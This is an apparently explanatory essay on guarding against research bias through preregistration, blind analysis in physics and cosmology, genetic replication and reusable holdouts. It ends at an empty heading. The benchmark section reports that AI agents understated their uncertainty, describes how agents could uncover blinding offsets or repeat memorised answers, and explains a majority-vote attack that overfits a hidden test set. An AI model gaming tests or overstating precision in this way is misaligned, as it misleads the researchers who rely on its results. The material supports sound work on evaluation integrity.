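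Jessica (2024) reports in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a post on Gelman's blog, that the retraction followed a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer and an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction removes a prominent piece of evidence that the reforms work, but it doesn't show that preregistration fails, because the central analysis was not preregistered. It also shows that even experts can wrongly describe an analysis as preregistered, and that reviewers may not notice.

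### What would show cause and effect

None of these comparisons can show what preregistration itself caused, because researchers chose whether to do it. The clearest test would be to recruit researchers about to begin a study and randomly assign half to preregister a detailed plan. The organisers would collect every result, published or not, which would remove publication bias. They could also assign a third group to registered reports to measure the added effect of early review and guaranteed publication.

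It would still be hard to identify p-hacking because, as Ofosu and Posner point out, a study without a plan leaves no record of what the researchers intended to test. Asking the comparison group to write down their intentions would give them a plan and spoil the comparison. One solution would be to repeat each study with a large new sample and compare how often each group's findings held up. It would be cheaper to give both groups datasets in which no effect exists, as Gunsilius and colleagues did with AI agents, and count the false positives.

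No experiment of this kind on human researchers seems to have been published by late 2026. O'Mahony wrote in 2023 that further research was needed to establish causal effects. In May 2026, Wiseman and Watt called their own findings "indicative rather than definitive" because researchers had not been randomly assigned to preregister.

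## Whether hiding the answer prevents bias in physics and cosmology

Many physicists guard against bias with blind analysis. They work on the real data but conceal or alter whatever would give away the result until they have settled on a method. Unlike researchers bound by a preregistered plan, they can revise the method as often as they like until then, because they can't see which revisions bring the result closer to what they want. The logic is sound, but the evidence that blinding has made published results more accurate is mostly indirect.

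### Stopping when the result looks right

Suppose a physicist measures a constant and gets a value far from the accepted one. The physicist looks for mistakes, corrects them, and publishes once the result agrees with the accepted value. Every correction may be right, but mistakes that push the result towards that value will probably remain, because the search ended too soon. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman call this stopping bias and say it is probably the most common kind of experimenter's bias in their field.

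Frank Dunnington took precautions against bias in 1932, when measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation depended on an angle in the apparatus, so Dunnington asked the machinist to make it close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and did not learn the exact angle until the rest of the work was done.

Published values suggest that knowing the expected answer can bias a measurement. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 agreed with one another but differed from the modern value by about 17 km/s. The physicist Raymond Birge later suggested that investigators stop looking for errors once their result is close to the accepted value.

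Klein and Roodman also examined four quantities in particle physics, including the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each measurement with the average published before it and with the modern value, using chi-squared, which divides each difference by the stated uncertainty, squares the result and adds up the squares. With accurate uncertainties, chi-squared should have been about 83. It was 131 for the earlier averages and 250 for the modern values, so the measurements were closer to what physicists believed at the time than to what they believe now.

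This pattern could have arisen without bias, since successive experiments often used similar techniques and could have shared an undiscovered flaw. Klein and Roodman also chose the four quantities themselves, and they call the evidence for bias circumstantial.

Bias can also enter when physicists choose their cuts, the filters that separate interesting events from background. Klein and Roodman give an example with 2,500 background events and ten cuts that should each keep 90% of them, leaving about 872. If the physicists can see the result and choose cuts that each keep 1% too many, about 963 events remain. The extra 91 are about three times the normal random variation (√872 ≈ 30), so the excess looks like fairly strong evidence of a new particle. They add that a bias of 1% per cut is not easy to reach in practice.

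### A closed signal region

When physicists know where a signal would appear, they can hide that part of the data. Experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which began the modern use of blind analysis around 1990, searched for a kaon decaying into a muon and an electron. Such a decay would have a recognisable combination of mass and momentum, so the team hid all events in that range and chose their selection criteria using the events outside it. When they then looked in the hidden range, they found no events, so they published an upper limit on how often the decay occurs.

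If the physicists had seen the events one at a time, they could have found a reason to keep or reject almost any of them, because nearly every event, according to Klein and Roodman, has something unusual about it.

Physicists who hide the answer from themselves may miss something obvious. The physicist Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare pion decay in which the team concentrated on reducing background, because an earlier experiment had put the rate at no more than about one in a million. When the team heard that a group at CERN had seen the decay at about a hundred times that rate, they looked in the right place and found a signal they could have seen on the first day. Leaving a small sample of the data open would prevent such an oversight.

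### A secret offset

Physicists making a precise measurement of one number can hide the result by adding a secret amount to it. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast muons, heavier relatives of electrons, wobble in a magnetic field. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found a value that differed from the theoretical prediction by about 2.4 parts per million, a possible sign of undiscovered particles, so the Fermilab team knew which result would cause excitement.

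Two Fermilab staff outside the Muon g-2 collaboration changed the frequency of the clock that timed the detectors. They set it somewhere between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz instead of the normal 40 MHz, according to *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021). The clock was then covered and locked, and independent Fermilab scientists checked it weekly, according to *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020).

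Suppose the muons' true frequency is 229,080 Hz and the secret clock setting is 39.998 MHz. The clock runs slower than the analysts think, so they underestimate every time interval and overestimate the frequency:

229,080 × 40 / 39.998 ≈ 229,091.5 Hz.

The result is about 11.5 Hz too high. The analysts know only that the error is between 5.7 and 17.2 Hz. That range is much wider than the disagreement with theory, which was about 0.55 Hz, so they can't tell whether their result supports the theory. They can still check whether the result is consistent across detectors and time periods, because the clock shifts all of these equally. At the end, they learn the clock setting and multiply the result by 39.998/40 to correct it.

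A second layer of offsets kept the analysts from influencing one another. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, describe five teams, each with a different unknown offset in its software. The KTeV experiment on kaons, which first used a hidden offset, also randomly reversed the sign of its result so that analysts could not tell whether a correction had raised or lowered it. The KTeV analysts had to remove the reversal early to assess their uncertainties.

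### Altered catalogues

Cosmologists draw many conclusions from the same catalogue of galaxies, so hiding one number may not be enough to prevent bias. The Dark Energy Survey measures how the gravity of intervening matter distorts the shapes of distant galaxies. For its first year of data, the team rescaled the galaxy shapes by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which made matter look more or less clumped than it is.

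The Dark Energy Survey altered its measurements of galaxy shapes by a secret factor to hide the answer from its analysts, but this partly failed. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017) reports that the procedure for correcting errors in the shapes treated the factor as an error and removed much of it. The answer probably stayed hidden anyway, because only a few people knew about the problem before the results were revealed, and the team had also banned comparisons with theory.

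*Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2021) describes three layers of blinding in the survey's later analysis. The team altered the measured galaxy shapes, then shifted the summary measurements by the difference between the predictions of two cosmological models, and finally hid the numbers on the axes of the graphs. They removed each layer only after the analysis had passed a set of tests chosen beforehand.

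The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies in three dimensions. It estimates their distances from redshift, the stretching of their light. To blind the data, its team changed the galaxies' redshifts and weights so that the catalogue resembled one from a universe with a different expansion history. *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme* (2024) tested the method on simulated catalogues, then altered the already blinded real catalogue a second time. The quality of the fits hardly changed, which suggests that the alterations hid the answer without spoiling the data.

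A simpler method is to give analysts several catalogues. In *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023), the team analysed three, one real and two fake, without knowing which was real. This triples some of the work, but the analysts can examine every catalogue as closely as they like.

### Fake signals inserted in secret

Physicists can also add false events to the data. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada measured neutrinos from the Sun by counting the neutrons that the neutrinos released. For its second measurement, the team added an unknown number of neutrons from another source and removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%. After the team undid both changes, the result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, which agreed well with the earlier 5.09 million.

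LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, used fake signals to test its scientists as well as its software. A few people had permission to move the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would, without telling their colleagues. On 16 September 2010, LIGO and its European partner Virgo recorded what looked like two dense stars or black holes merging. The scientists nicknamed it the "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong event less than once in 7,000 years, and they had written a paper announcing the discovery by the time they opened an envelope in March 2011 and learned that the signal was fake.

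The exercise showed that the collaboration could find a signal and carry the analysis through to a finished paper. It also gave everyone a reason to examine any promising event sceptically. However, a single success is weak evidence of how often the collaboration would miss a real signal.

### Mistakes found after the answer is revealed

The Muon g-2 team reveals its answer in steps. After independent reviews, the analysis groups switch to a common secret offset and compare results. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), the collaboration must then agree unanimously to reveal the clock setting. Wright's *Mismatch with Standard-Model Predictions Reaches 5 Sigma* describes how, for the 2023 result, members met in Liverpool and entered figures from two sealed envelopes into a computer.

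Physicists disagree about what to do if they find a mistake after unblinding. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) calls an analysis fully blind only if the team accepts the result without changing any step. In *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results*, the team similarly decided in advance to publish whatever they found. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong, and ask only that the paper state what changed after unblinding. Their rule seems better, but it allows stopping bias to return, since teams will search harder for mistakes when a result surprises them.

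Changes after unblinding are fairly common in cosmology. Four teams described theirs unusually clearly, in *KiDS+VIKING-450* (2018), a later *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2018), *Monte Carlo Control Loops for cosmic shear cosmology with DES Year 1* (2019) and *KiDS-1000 Cosmology* (2020).

| Analysis | Change after unblinding | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| *KiDS+VIKING-450* | Longer computer run and different starting assumptions, mostly planned beforehand | None |
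| *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2018) | Replaced a wrong data file from the Planck satellite | Little change in the estimates, but a different score when comparing models |
| *Monte Carlo Control Loops* | Corrected a mistake in the predicted signal | Not noticeable |
| *KiDS-1000 Cosmology* | Recalculated the measurement errors | Main result moved by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations |

These changes were too small to have turned a disappointing result into a welcome one. The 2017 paper from the Dark Energy Survey is a harder case. After submitting it, the team investigated why their model fitted the data poorly and found two faults in their error estimates and a small bug in their galaxy selection. Correcting the error estimates greatly improved the fit. The corrections appear justified, but the team might never have looked for the faults if the fit had been good. By contrast, *Dark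 Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) dropped one of six groups of galaxies after that group failed a test while the results were still hidden.

Blinding can also fail by accident. *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026) reports that its main authors saw their results early by mistake, and that the team found a bug after the official unblinding and had to rerun the analysis. The team says neither event influenced its choices. It had also sketched three versions of the results section beforehand, which left less room to adapt the interpretation to the answer.

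### Evidence that blinding works

No one in physics seems to have directly compared blinded and unblinded analyses of the same data. Klein and Roodman argue for blinding from the history of published values and on the grounds that nobody can steer towards an answer they can't see. Agreement between blinded results is encouraging, but it doesn't show that unblinded analyses would have disagreed.

The closest experimental test of blinding comes from psychology. In the Many-Analysts Religion Project, 120 teams studied the same dataset. The organisers had 61 teams preregister their analyses and blinded the other 59, who developed theirs on an altered version of the data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, probably because they had already seen the data's quirks. But every team used one of the two safeguards, so the project can't show how much bias blinding removed.

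Blinding also protects only the measurement, not the theoretical prediction it is compared with. In 2021, the combined muon results differed from theory by 4.2 standard deviations. Scientific American's *Do Wobbling Muons Point the Way to New Physics?* reports that Fermilab's later results confirmed the measured value, with a final precision of 127 parts per billion, but that revised theoretical calculations have put the discrepancy in doubt.

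Hiding the answer also does not remove chance fluctuations. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, both reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV. CMS had fixed its criteria for selecting events before looking at that range of masses. In the ATLAS data, the excess was 3.6 standard deviations, which chance would produce at a given mass about once in 6,000 tries. But ATLAS had searched many masses, and the chance of so large an excess at one or more of them was about 2%. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle. By August 2016, both experiments had collected roughly four times as much new data as in 2015, and the excess was gone.

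Blinding can stop physicists from choosing cuts that enlarge a fluctuation, but it does not remove a fluctuation already in the data. Klein and Roodman add that searches for new particles are hard to blind because nobody knows which mass to hide.

### Agents tested on hidden values

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used blinding to test AI agents. An agent received one simulated dataset from the CMS experiment, web access, and up to 7.5 hours to write an analysis program. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on 10 to 40 other simulated datasets that the agent never saw, with different true values. The four tasks were measuring the Higgs boson's mass, measuring its width, and calibrating two kinds of detector measurement.

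A score of 100% means the agent matched an expert's analysis, and 50% means it did roughly as well as the expert would with half the data. Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 38% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No open-weight model (one that anyone can download) exceeded 10%. Six Gemini sessions beat the expert on one calibration task, although the expert's analysis had allowed for sources of error that the simulations did not contain.

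Reliability was a larger problem than peak ability. On the Higgs mass task, Opus scored 89% in its best session but averaged 49%. Giving agents an expert's plan did not help.

Agents also tended to understate their uncertainty. Under the scoring formula, an agent that matched the expert's accuracy but reported half the uncertainty would score only about 20%. In a real experiment, where nobody knows the true value, understating the uncertainty would make the result look more precise than it was.

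The hidden values also expose agents that merely remember the answer. The Higgs boson's mass is about 125 GeV, a value that models have learned in training. If the mass in a simulated world is 115 GeV, an agent that reports 125 GeV is clearly wrong.

Blinding can still work when analysts know the published value, as long as the data are new. The Muon g-2 analysts knew Brookhaven's result, but they could not use it to work out the secret clock setting, because the new measurement might have come out differently. The same would be true of an AI agent if it could not read the setting from a file or recreate it by running the program that generated it.

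A secret offset is much easier to work out with old data. Card and Krueger reported that employment rose by 2.76 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. Suppose a custodian secretly added five jobs to the change at every New Jersey restaurant. An agent that remembered the paper could repeat the original calculation, get 7.76 and subtract 2.76 to find the offset.

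Researchers could instead have the agent develop its method on simulated surveys with many different true effects, then freeze the program before running it on the real survey. The simulations would show whether the method works. But if several methods worked, the agent could still choose the one it remembered as giving the published answer.

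## Whether required replication made genetic associations reliable

Around 2000, other teams failed to confirm most reported links between a gene and a disease. A decade later, they confirmed most new ones. This was partly because journals insisted on replication in a second group of people, but a much stricter significance threshold and larger samples probably did more to remove chance findings.

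### The candidate-gene era

Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. A SNP (single-nucleotide polymorphism) is a position where people differ by one letter, and each version is called a variant. When measuring SNPs was expensive, researchers picked a "candidate gene" that seemed biologically relevant to a disease and compared how common its variants were in people with and without the disease.

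*A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) found more than 600 reported associations. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times but consistently replicated only six. According to *Genetics in psychiatry*, "consistently" meant a positive result in at least 75% of the follow-up studies.

Well over half of the other 160 associations had been found again at least once, but this is weak evidence that they were real. If ten more teams test a variant that has no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a significant result. Still, some of the associations were probably genuine. A later analysis pooled 301 studies of 25 associations and supported eight. Two of the eight concerned schizophrenia, and the variants raised the odds of the disease by only about 12% and 7%.

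Most studies were too small to detect such effects. Only about 10% of the studies sampled in *Reporting of Human Genome Epidemiology (HuGE) association studies* had more than 1,000 participants. The 5% threshold was also too lenient when most guesses about genes were wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 variants, of which ten affect a disease, and their studies detect 20% of real effects. They will make two true discoveries and about 50 false ones.

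Even the replications could be unreliable. Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009), in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, describe how researchers tested other SNPs in the same region until one reached p < 0.05, then claimed to have confirmed the original finding. For example, European studies "confirmed" an Irish finding that linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia, but the studies implicated different variants.

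Researchers published more than 1,500 studies on over 200 candidate genes for depression, according to *Major Depressive Disorder*. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border and colleagues, 2019) reports preregistered tests of the 18 most studied genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. The tests found no clear evidence that variants in any of these genes affected depression, alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood abuse. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

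### A threshold for the whole genome

In a genome-wide association study, researchers measure hundreds of thousands or millions of SNPs in every participant and test each one, so they don't have to guess which gene matters. For a disease, they check whether a variant is more common among people with the disease, and for a trait such as height, whether people with the variant are taller on average.

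If no variant had any effect, a million independent tests at the 5% level would still give about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore needed a stricter threshold, and to set it they had to know how many independent tests a study contains. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together and tests of them overlap. The International HapMap Consortium, which catalogued common variants, estimated that testing them all in a stretch of 500,000 letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* applies this estimate to the whole genome:

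3,000,000,000 / 500,000 × 150 = 900,000 tests.

Geneticists round this up to a million and divide the usual 5% among the tests:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005, or 5 × 10⁻⁸.

At this threshold, a study of a trait that no variant affects has at most about a 5% chance of producing any false positives. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021) reports that two other groups arrived at almost the same threshold using different methods. A shared threshold also keeps researchers from lowering their standard after seeing the results.

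The threshold corrects for testing many variants against only one trait. A team that studies six traits should divide it by six, giving 8.3 × 10⁻⁹. Kraft and colleagues add that studies of people with African ancestry need a stricter threshold because their DNA is more diverse.

The stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the same effect, a study needs about five times as many people at a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ as at 0.05.

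### Confirmation in a second sample

In a standard two-stage design, researchers test every SNP in a discovery sample, then test only the most promising ones in a replication sample of different people. If 20 SNPs reach the second stage, the significance threshold there can be 0.05/20, or 0.0025. A SNP with no effect would pass that threshold in the same direction as in the discovery sample about once in 800 attempts.

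In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), a working group from the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute set out what should count as confirmation of a genetic association. Most of its criteria removed a choice that researchers had been able to exploit.

| Requirement for the second study | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| The same variant, or one that people almost always inherit with it | Searching nearby SNPs for a significant result |
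| The same or a very similar trait | Redefining the disease until the result is significant |
| The same direction and a similar size of effect | Counting a contradictory result as support |
| The same genetic model, at least at first | Trying several models of how the variant acts |
| A sample large enough to tell the effect from no effect | Reading too much into an inconclusive result |
| Preferably a separate dataset | Splitting one strong study into two weak ones |

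The first paper works much like a preregistered plan for the second, because it publicly fixes the variant, trait, direction of effect and model. The working group also asked researchers to disclose every known replication attempt, including failures, and urged journals to publish well-conducted negative studies.

Journals had started to ask for replication earlier. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* describes a 1999 editorial in *Nature Genetics* that asked authors for either an independent replication or biological evidence that the variant mattered. The working group, which included journal editors, allowed first reports to omit replication if authors called their findings preliminary. But by 2009, according to Kraft and colleagues, many leading journals would not publish an association without concrete evidence of replication.

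This rule is easier to enforce than trial registration, because an editor can see from the paper alone whether it includes a second sample. Even so, Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, found that at least 58% of the papers they collected had passed review without the minimum information needed to check their claims of replication.

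### The winner's curse

The first estimate of a newly discovered effect is usually too large, a bias geneticists call the winner's curse. It happens because researchers report only estimates that pass the significance threshold, and an estimate is more likely to pass if chance has inflated it.

Suppose a variant truly raises blood pressure by 0.40 units, and a study measures this effect with a standard error of 0.10. The estimate must exceed about 0.545 to reach p < 5 × 10⁻⁸. Only about 7% of such studies would reach that threshold, and their estimates would average 0.59, nearly 50% too high.

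The replication may then fail even though the effect is real. If the researchers plan a second study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.59 at the 5% level, its chance of detecting the true effect of 0.40 is slightly under half. But the second study's estimate is unbiased, as long as the researchers report it whatever it shows.

### How often associations are confirmed

Palmer and Pe'er measured replication across 100 papers on traits such as height and cholesterol. Each paper had its own threshold for testing a variant in a second sample. Of the 1,652 separate regions of DNA tested this way, 793 (48%) were significant at the 5% level in the second sample. The original estimates implied that about 91% should have been.

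The winner's curse explains most of this gap. After correcting for it, Palmer and Pe'er expected a replication rate of 54%. In the 39 papers that gave accurate sample sizes for each variant and used people of similar ancestry in both stages, they predicted that 458 of 707 regions would replicate, and 457 did. Many of the regions that failed to replicate therefore probably have real effects that the second sample was too small to detect.

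This result is reassuring, but the same researchers usually ran both stages, and Palmer and Pe'er warn that independent teams might have less success. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, found that the winner's curse was often not enough to explain failed replications, and that differences between studies also mattered.

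O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, ran a more independent check on 6,289 variants that had reached genome-wide significance (p < 5 × 10⁻⁸) in earlier studies of nine traits and diseases. They looked for the same associations in UK Biobank, a large British health database with none of the same participants.

| Associations | What counted as replication | Share replicated |
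|---|---|---|
| 166 candidate-gene associations (Hirschhorn and colleagues) | Positive in at least 75% of follow-up studies | 4% |
| 1,652 regions (Palmer and Pe'er) | p < 0.05 in the second sample | 48% |
| 707 of those regions, from the 39 papers | p < 0.05 in the second sample | 65% |
| 6,289 variants (O'Sullivan and Ioannidis) | p < 5 × 10⁻⁸ in UK Biobank, same direction | 85% |

These percentages are not directly comparable because each study defined replication differently. The 85% also counts neighbouring variants separately, so a few well-confirmed regions could raise it. Still, the improvement since the candidate-gene era is too large for different definitions alone to explain.

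In UK Biobank, 95% of the associations with measured traits such as blood pressure replicated, compared with 58% of those with diseases. Among the diseases, the rate was 94% for coronary artery disease, 56% for asthma and 53% for eczema. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis suggest that health records define some diseases inconsistently, and that the UK Biobank samples may have been too small to detect some weak effects.

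### What caused the improvement

The threshold, the larger samples, the shared data and the replication rule came into use at about the same time, so no comparison cleanly separates their effects, though each deals with a different problem.

The significance threshold is the main safeguard against chance findings. Chen and colleagues simulated what would happen if geneticists relaxed it to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The share of additional discoveries that were false was 18% in studies of about 20,000 people and 8% in studies of more than 120,000.

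However, a strict threshold is of little use in a small study because almost nothing passes it. Kraft and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a fairly common variant that raises the odds of type 2 diabetes by 20%. One study, with 1,924 patients and 2,938 other people, had a 13% chance. Adding a second study raised the chance to 55%, and adding a third raised it to 82%.

Geneticists could reach these numbers only by sharing data. The three diabetes teams exchanged their strongest results before publication, so each could check its findings in the others' samples. Sharing also helped them work out why one team found a strong link between diabetes and the gene FTO but another did not. FTO affects diabetes through body weight, and the second team had chosen patients and healthy people of similar body mass index.

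Required replication guards against errors that a low p-value can't rule out, such as a laboratory fault that affects patients' samples more than other people's. It also gave teams a reason to cooperate, since a team without a second sample might not get published. But it probably removed fewer chance findings than the significance threshold did, because few would have passed the threshold.

### Combining the samples

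Many geneticists now analyse all their data together, because holding back a replication sample makes real effects harder to find. If a full sample has an 80% chance of detecting a variant at the significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, splitting it in half and requiring the variant to pass that threshold in the first half reduces the chance to about 16%. Researchers can recover some of the loss by letting weaker results through to the second stage, but Kraft and colleagues say that testing every variant in the whole sample is still more powerful. Two stages were originally used mainly to save money on measuring SNPs, which has since become much cheaper.

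*Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication* (Huffman, 2018) compares two UK Biobank studies of how heart rate responds to exercise. One team divided its participants into a discovery group of about 40,000 and a replication group of about 27,000. Only half of the regions significant in its full sample had also been significant in the discovery group. The other team analysed all of its 58,818 participants together, with no replication sample. It found some regions that the first team's discovery stage had missed, including two that an independent study had already linked to resting heart rate.

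No other database had enough exercise tests for a separate replication. Huffman argues that strict replication is not always necessary before publishing findings about common variants in very large samples, though rare variants require more caution. Splitting one database is an imperfect substitute for a new study, because the same organisation collected and processed both halves.

When many separate studies pool their results, researchers can still check whether an effect appears consistently across them. Kraft and colleagues think that strong, consistent evidence of this kind can meet the requirement for replication. But the combined estimate includes the discovery data, so some of the winner's curse remains.

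A combined analysis can also make a weak replication look stronger. *GWAS on short tandem repeats identifies genetic mechanisms in Alzheimer’s disease* reports 14 significant associations with repeated stretches of DNA. In a second sample with only 185 diagnosed patients and 2,803 people who counted as partial cases, two replicated after correction for multiple tests, and four more reached p < 0.05. The paper counts 12 of the 14 as having direct or indirect support, partly because adding the second sample to the first lowered their p-values. Thirteen of the 14 effects pointed in the same direction in both samples. That would be unlikely if most were false and the regions were independent, but it doesn't show which ones are real.

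### Errors that both samples share

A second sample can repeat the first sample's bias. The best-known example is population stratification, in which patients and healthy people differ in ancestry.

Suppose a variant makes up 40% of the copies of a gene in the south of a country and 20% in the north. It has no effect on a disease, but the disease is more common in the south because of diet. If 60% of the patients and 50% of the healthy people come from the south, the variant's frequency will be 32% among patients and 30% among healthy people. It will seem to raise the odds of disease by about 10%, which is as large as many real genetic effects. A second study that recruits people in the same way will find the same false association, and a larger sample will make it more statistically significant.

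Researchers can reduce this bias by using the rest of each person's DNA to estimate and adjust for ancestry. They can also test the variant in a population with a different history, where the same accidental link between ancestry and diet is less likely. But a failure to replicate there is hard to interpret, because the measured variant is often only located near the one that affects the disease, and the two may not occur together in the other population. Palmer and Pe'er found that even the associations with the best chance of replicating did so less often than expected when the two samples came from different continental ancestries.

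## How many times held-back data can be used

Geneticists usually test each finding once in a second sample, but a custodian who holds test data for AI agents may get thousands of requests to score models on the same data. Each score reveals a little about the data, so with enough scores an agent can fit its model to a test set it has never seen. This has happened much less in practice than theory allows, and custodians can delay it considerably by revealing less in each answer.

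### How a test set wears out

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses at random will get about 50% right, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so it will rarely score above 53%. But if an analyst submits 1,000 such models, each guessing independently, the best will typically score about 55%, even though it would get only about 50% of new questions right.

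The analyst can do much better by combining the models. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which the analyst submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. On this test set, the kept models beat chance by about 1.3 points on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The vote would score about 57% with 100 submissions and about 71% with 1,000, but it would still be guessing on any new question.

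This can happen without anyone cheating. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that the attack resembles ensembling, the ordinary practice of combining several models.

How much reuse distorts test scores depends on whether the analyst uses earlier scores to choose later models. If the analyst fixes k models in advance, the largest error in their scores on n test items grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k / n). Going from 100 models to 10,000 raises the first figure by about 40% and the second tenfold.

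### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to answer many more questions from the same holdout. The analyst can study the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout, which works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program calculates its accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
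2. The program compares the gap between the two with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the training accuracy, which the analyst could have calculated anyway.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the program returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
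5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

For example, if a model scores 71% on the training data and 70% on the holdout, the analyst gets back 71% and learns only that the two roughly agree. If it scores 63% and 51%, the analyst gets a number near 51% and has one fewer correction left.

The noise ensures that replacing any one item in the holdout barely changes the probability of each answer, so the analyst can't learn much about any single item. Computer scientists call this property differential privacy and originally developed it to protect people's records.

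Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error of the model's true accuracy until the budget runs out. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, so doubling the holdout roughly squares the number allowed. The number of overfitted models the program can correct grows more slowly, at a little less than the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the holdout allows nearly four times as many corrections.

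They also tried the method on simulated data with 10,000 training items, 10,000 holdout items and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the answers. An analyst picked 500 variables that seemed to predict the answer in both sets and combined them. The ordinary holdout reported an accuracy of over 63%, when the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout's estimates stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the variables carried information about the answers, the analyst could still find a good model with Thresholdout.

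The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. The published formula requires about 69 million holdout items to guarantee, with 95% probability, errors of at most 5 points for 1,000 questions and ten corrections. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the limits grow than for setting them in practice.

Nakkiran and Błasiok also object that an analyst who searches aggressively will propose many overfitted claims, each of which uses up part of the budget. This objection applies particularly to AI agents.

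### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their method, the Ladder, for contests in which a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard keeps showing the old score.

Suppose the margin is 1 point and a team's first four models score 70.2%, 70.9%, 69.5% and 71.6%. The leaderboard would show 70% after each of the first three and 72% after the fourth. The team would not learn that its second model scored slightly higher than its first, a difference that could easily be luck. The leaderboard can change only about 100 times, even if the team submits a million models.

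The error in the best score therefore grows at most as the cube root of log(kn) / n, so the number of submissions, k, affects this limit only through its logarithm. However, the team gets no score for a model that does not improve on its previous best.

Organisers may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the two models. When they tested this version on 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, the rankings hardly changed. The contest had shown little overfitting, so this test shows mainly that the Ladder does no harm. In a simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden answers, Kaggle's usual scoring became badly misleading, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth.

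The Ladder has weaknesses too. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a participant can still overfit the leaderboard severely when the test set is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. This matters for AI-run studies because one person can easily run a hundred agents.

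### How much each answer reveals

An exact score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. A score rounded to the nearest percentage point carries at most 6.7 bits, and a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit.

Rounding helps less than these figures suggest. The majority-vote attack only requires knowing roughly which models beat 50%, and Blum and Hardt show that it works even if each score is off by as much as 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points on 1,000 questions. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places at the time, which hid almost nothing useful to an attacker.

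Pass-or-fail answers protect the data only when one of the two is rare, because an analyst who hears "fail" nearly every time learns very little. If the pass mark were 50%, the answers would give an attacker exactly the information needed for the vote. A second method from Dwork and colleagues therefore limits both the total number of questions and the number of times the rarer answer can occur.

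The limit on passes also matters a lot in Nakkiran and Błasiok's journal scheme. With 100 submissions, allowing three passes instead of one would lower the threshold for each test from 0.0005 to 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is as strict as the threshold for the whole genome.

### Retesting ImageNet and Kaggle

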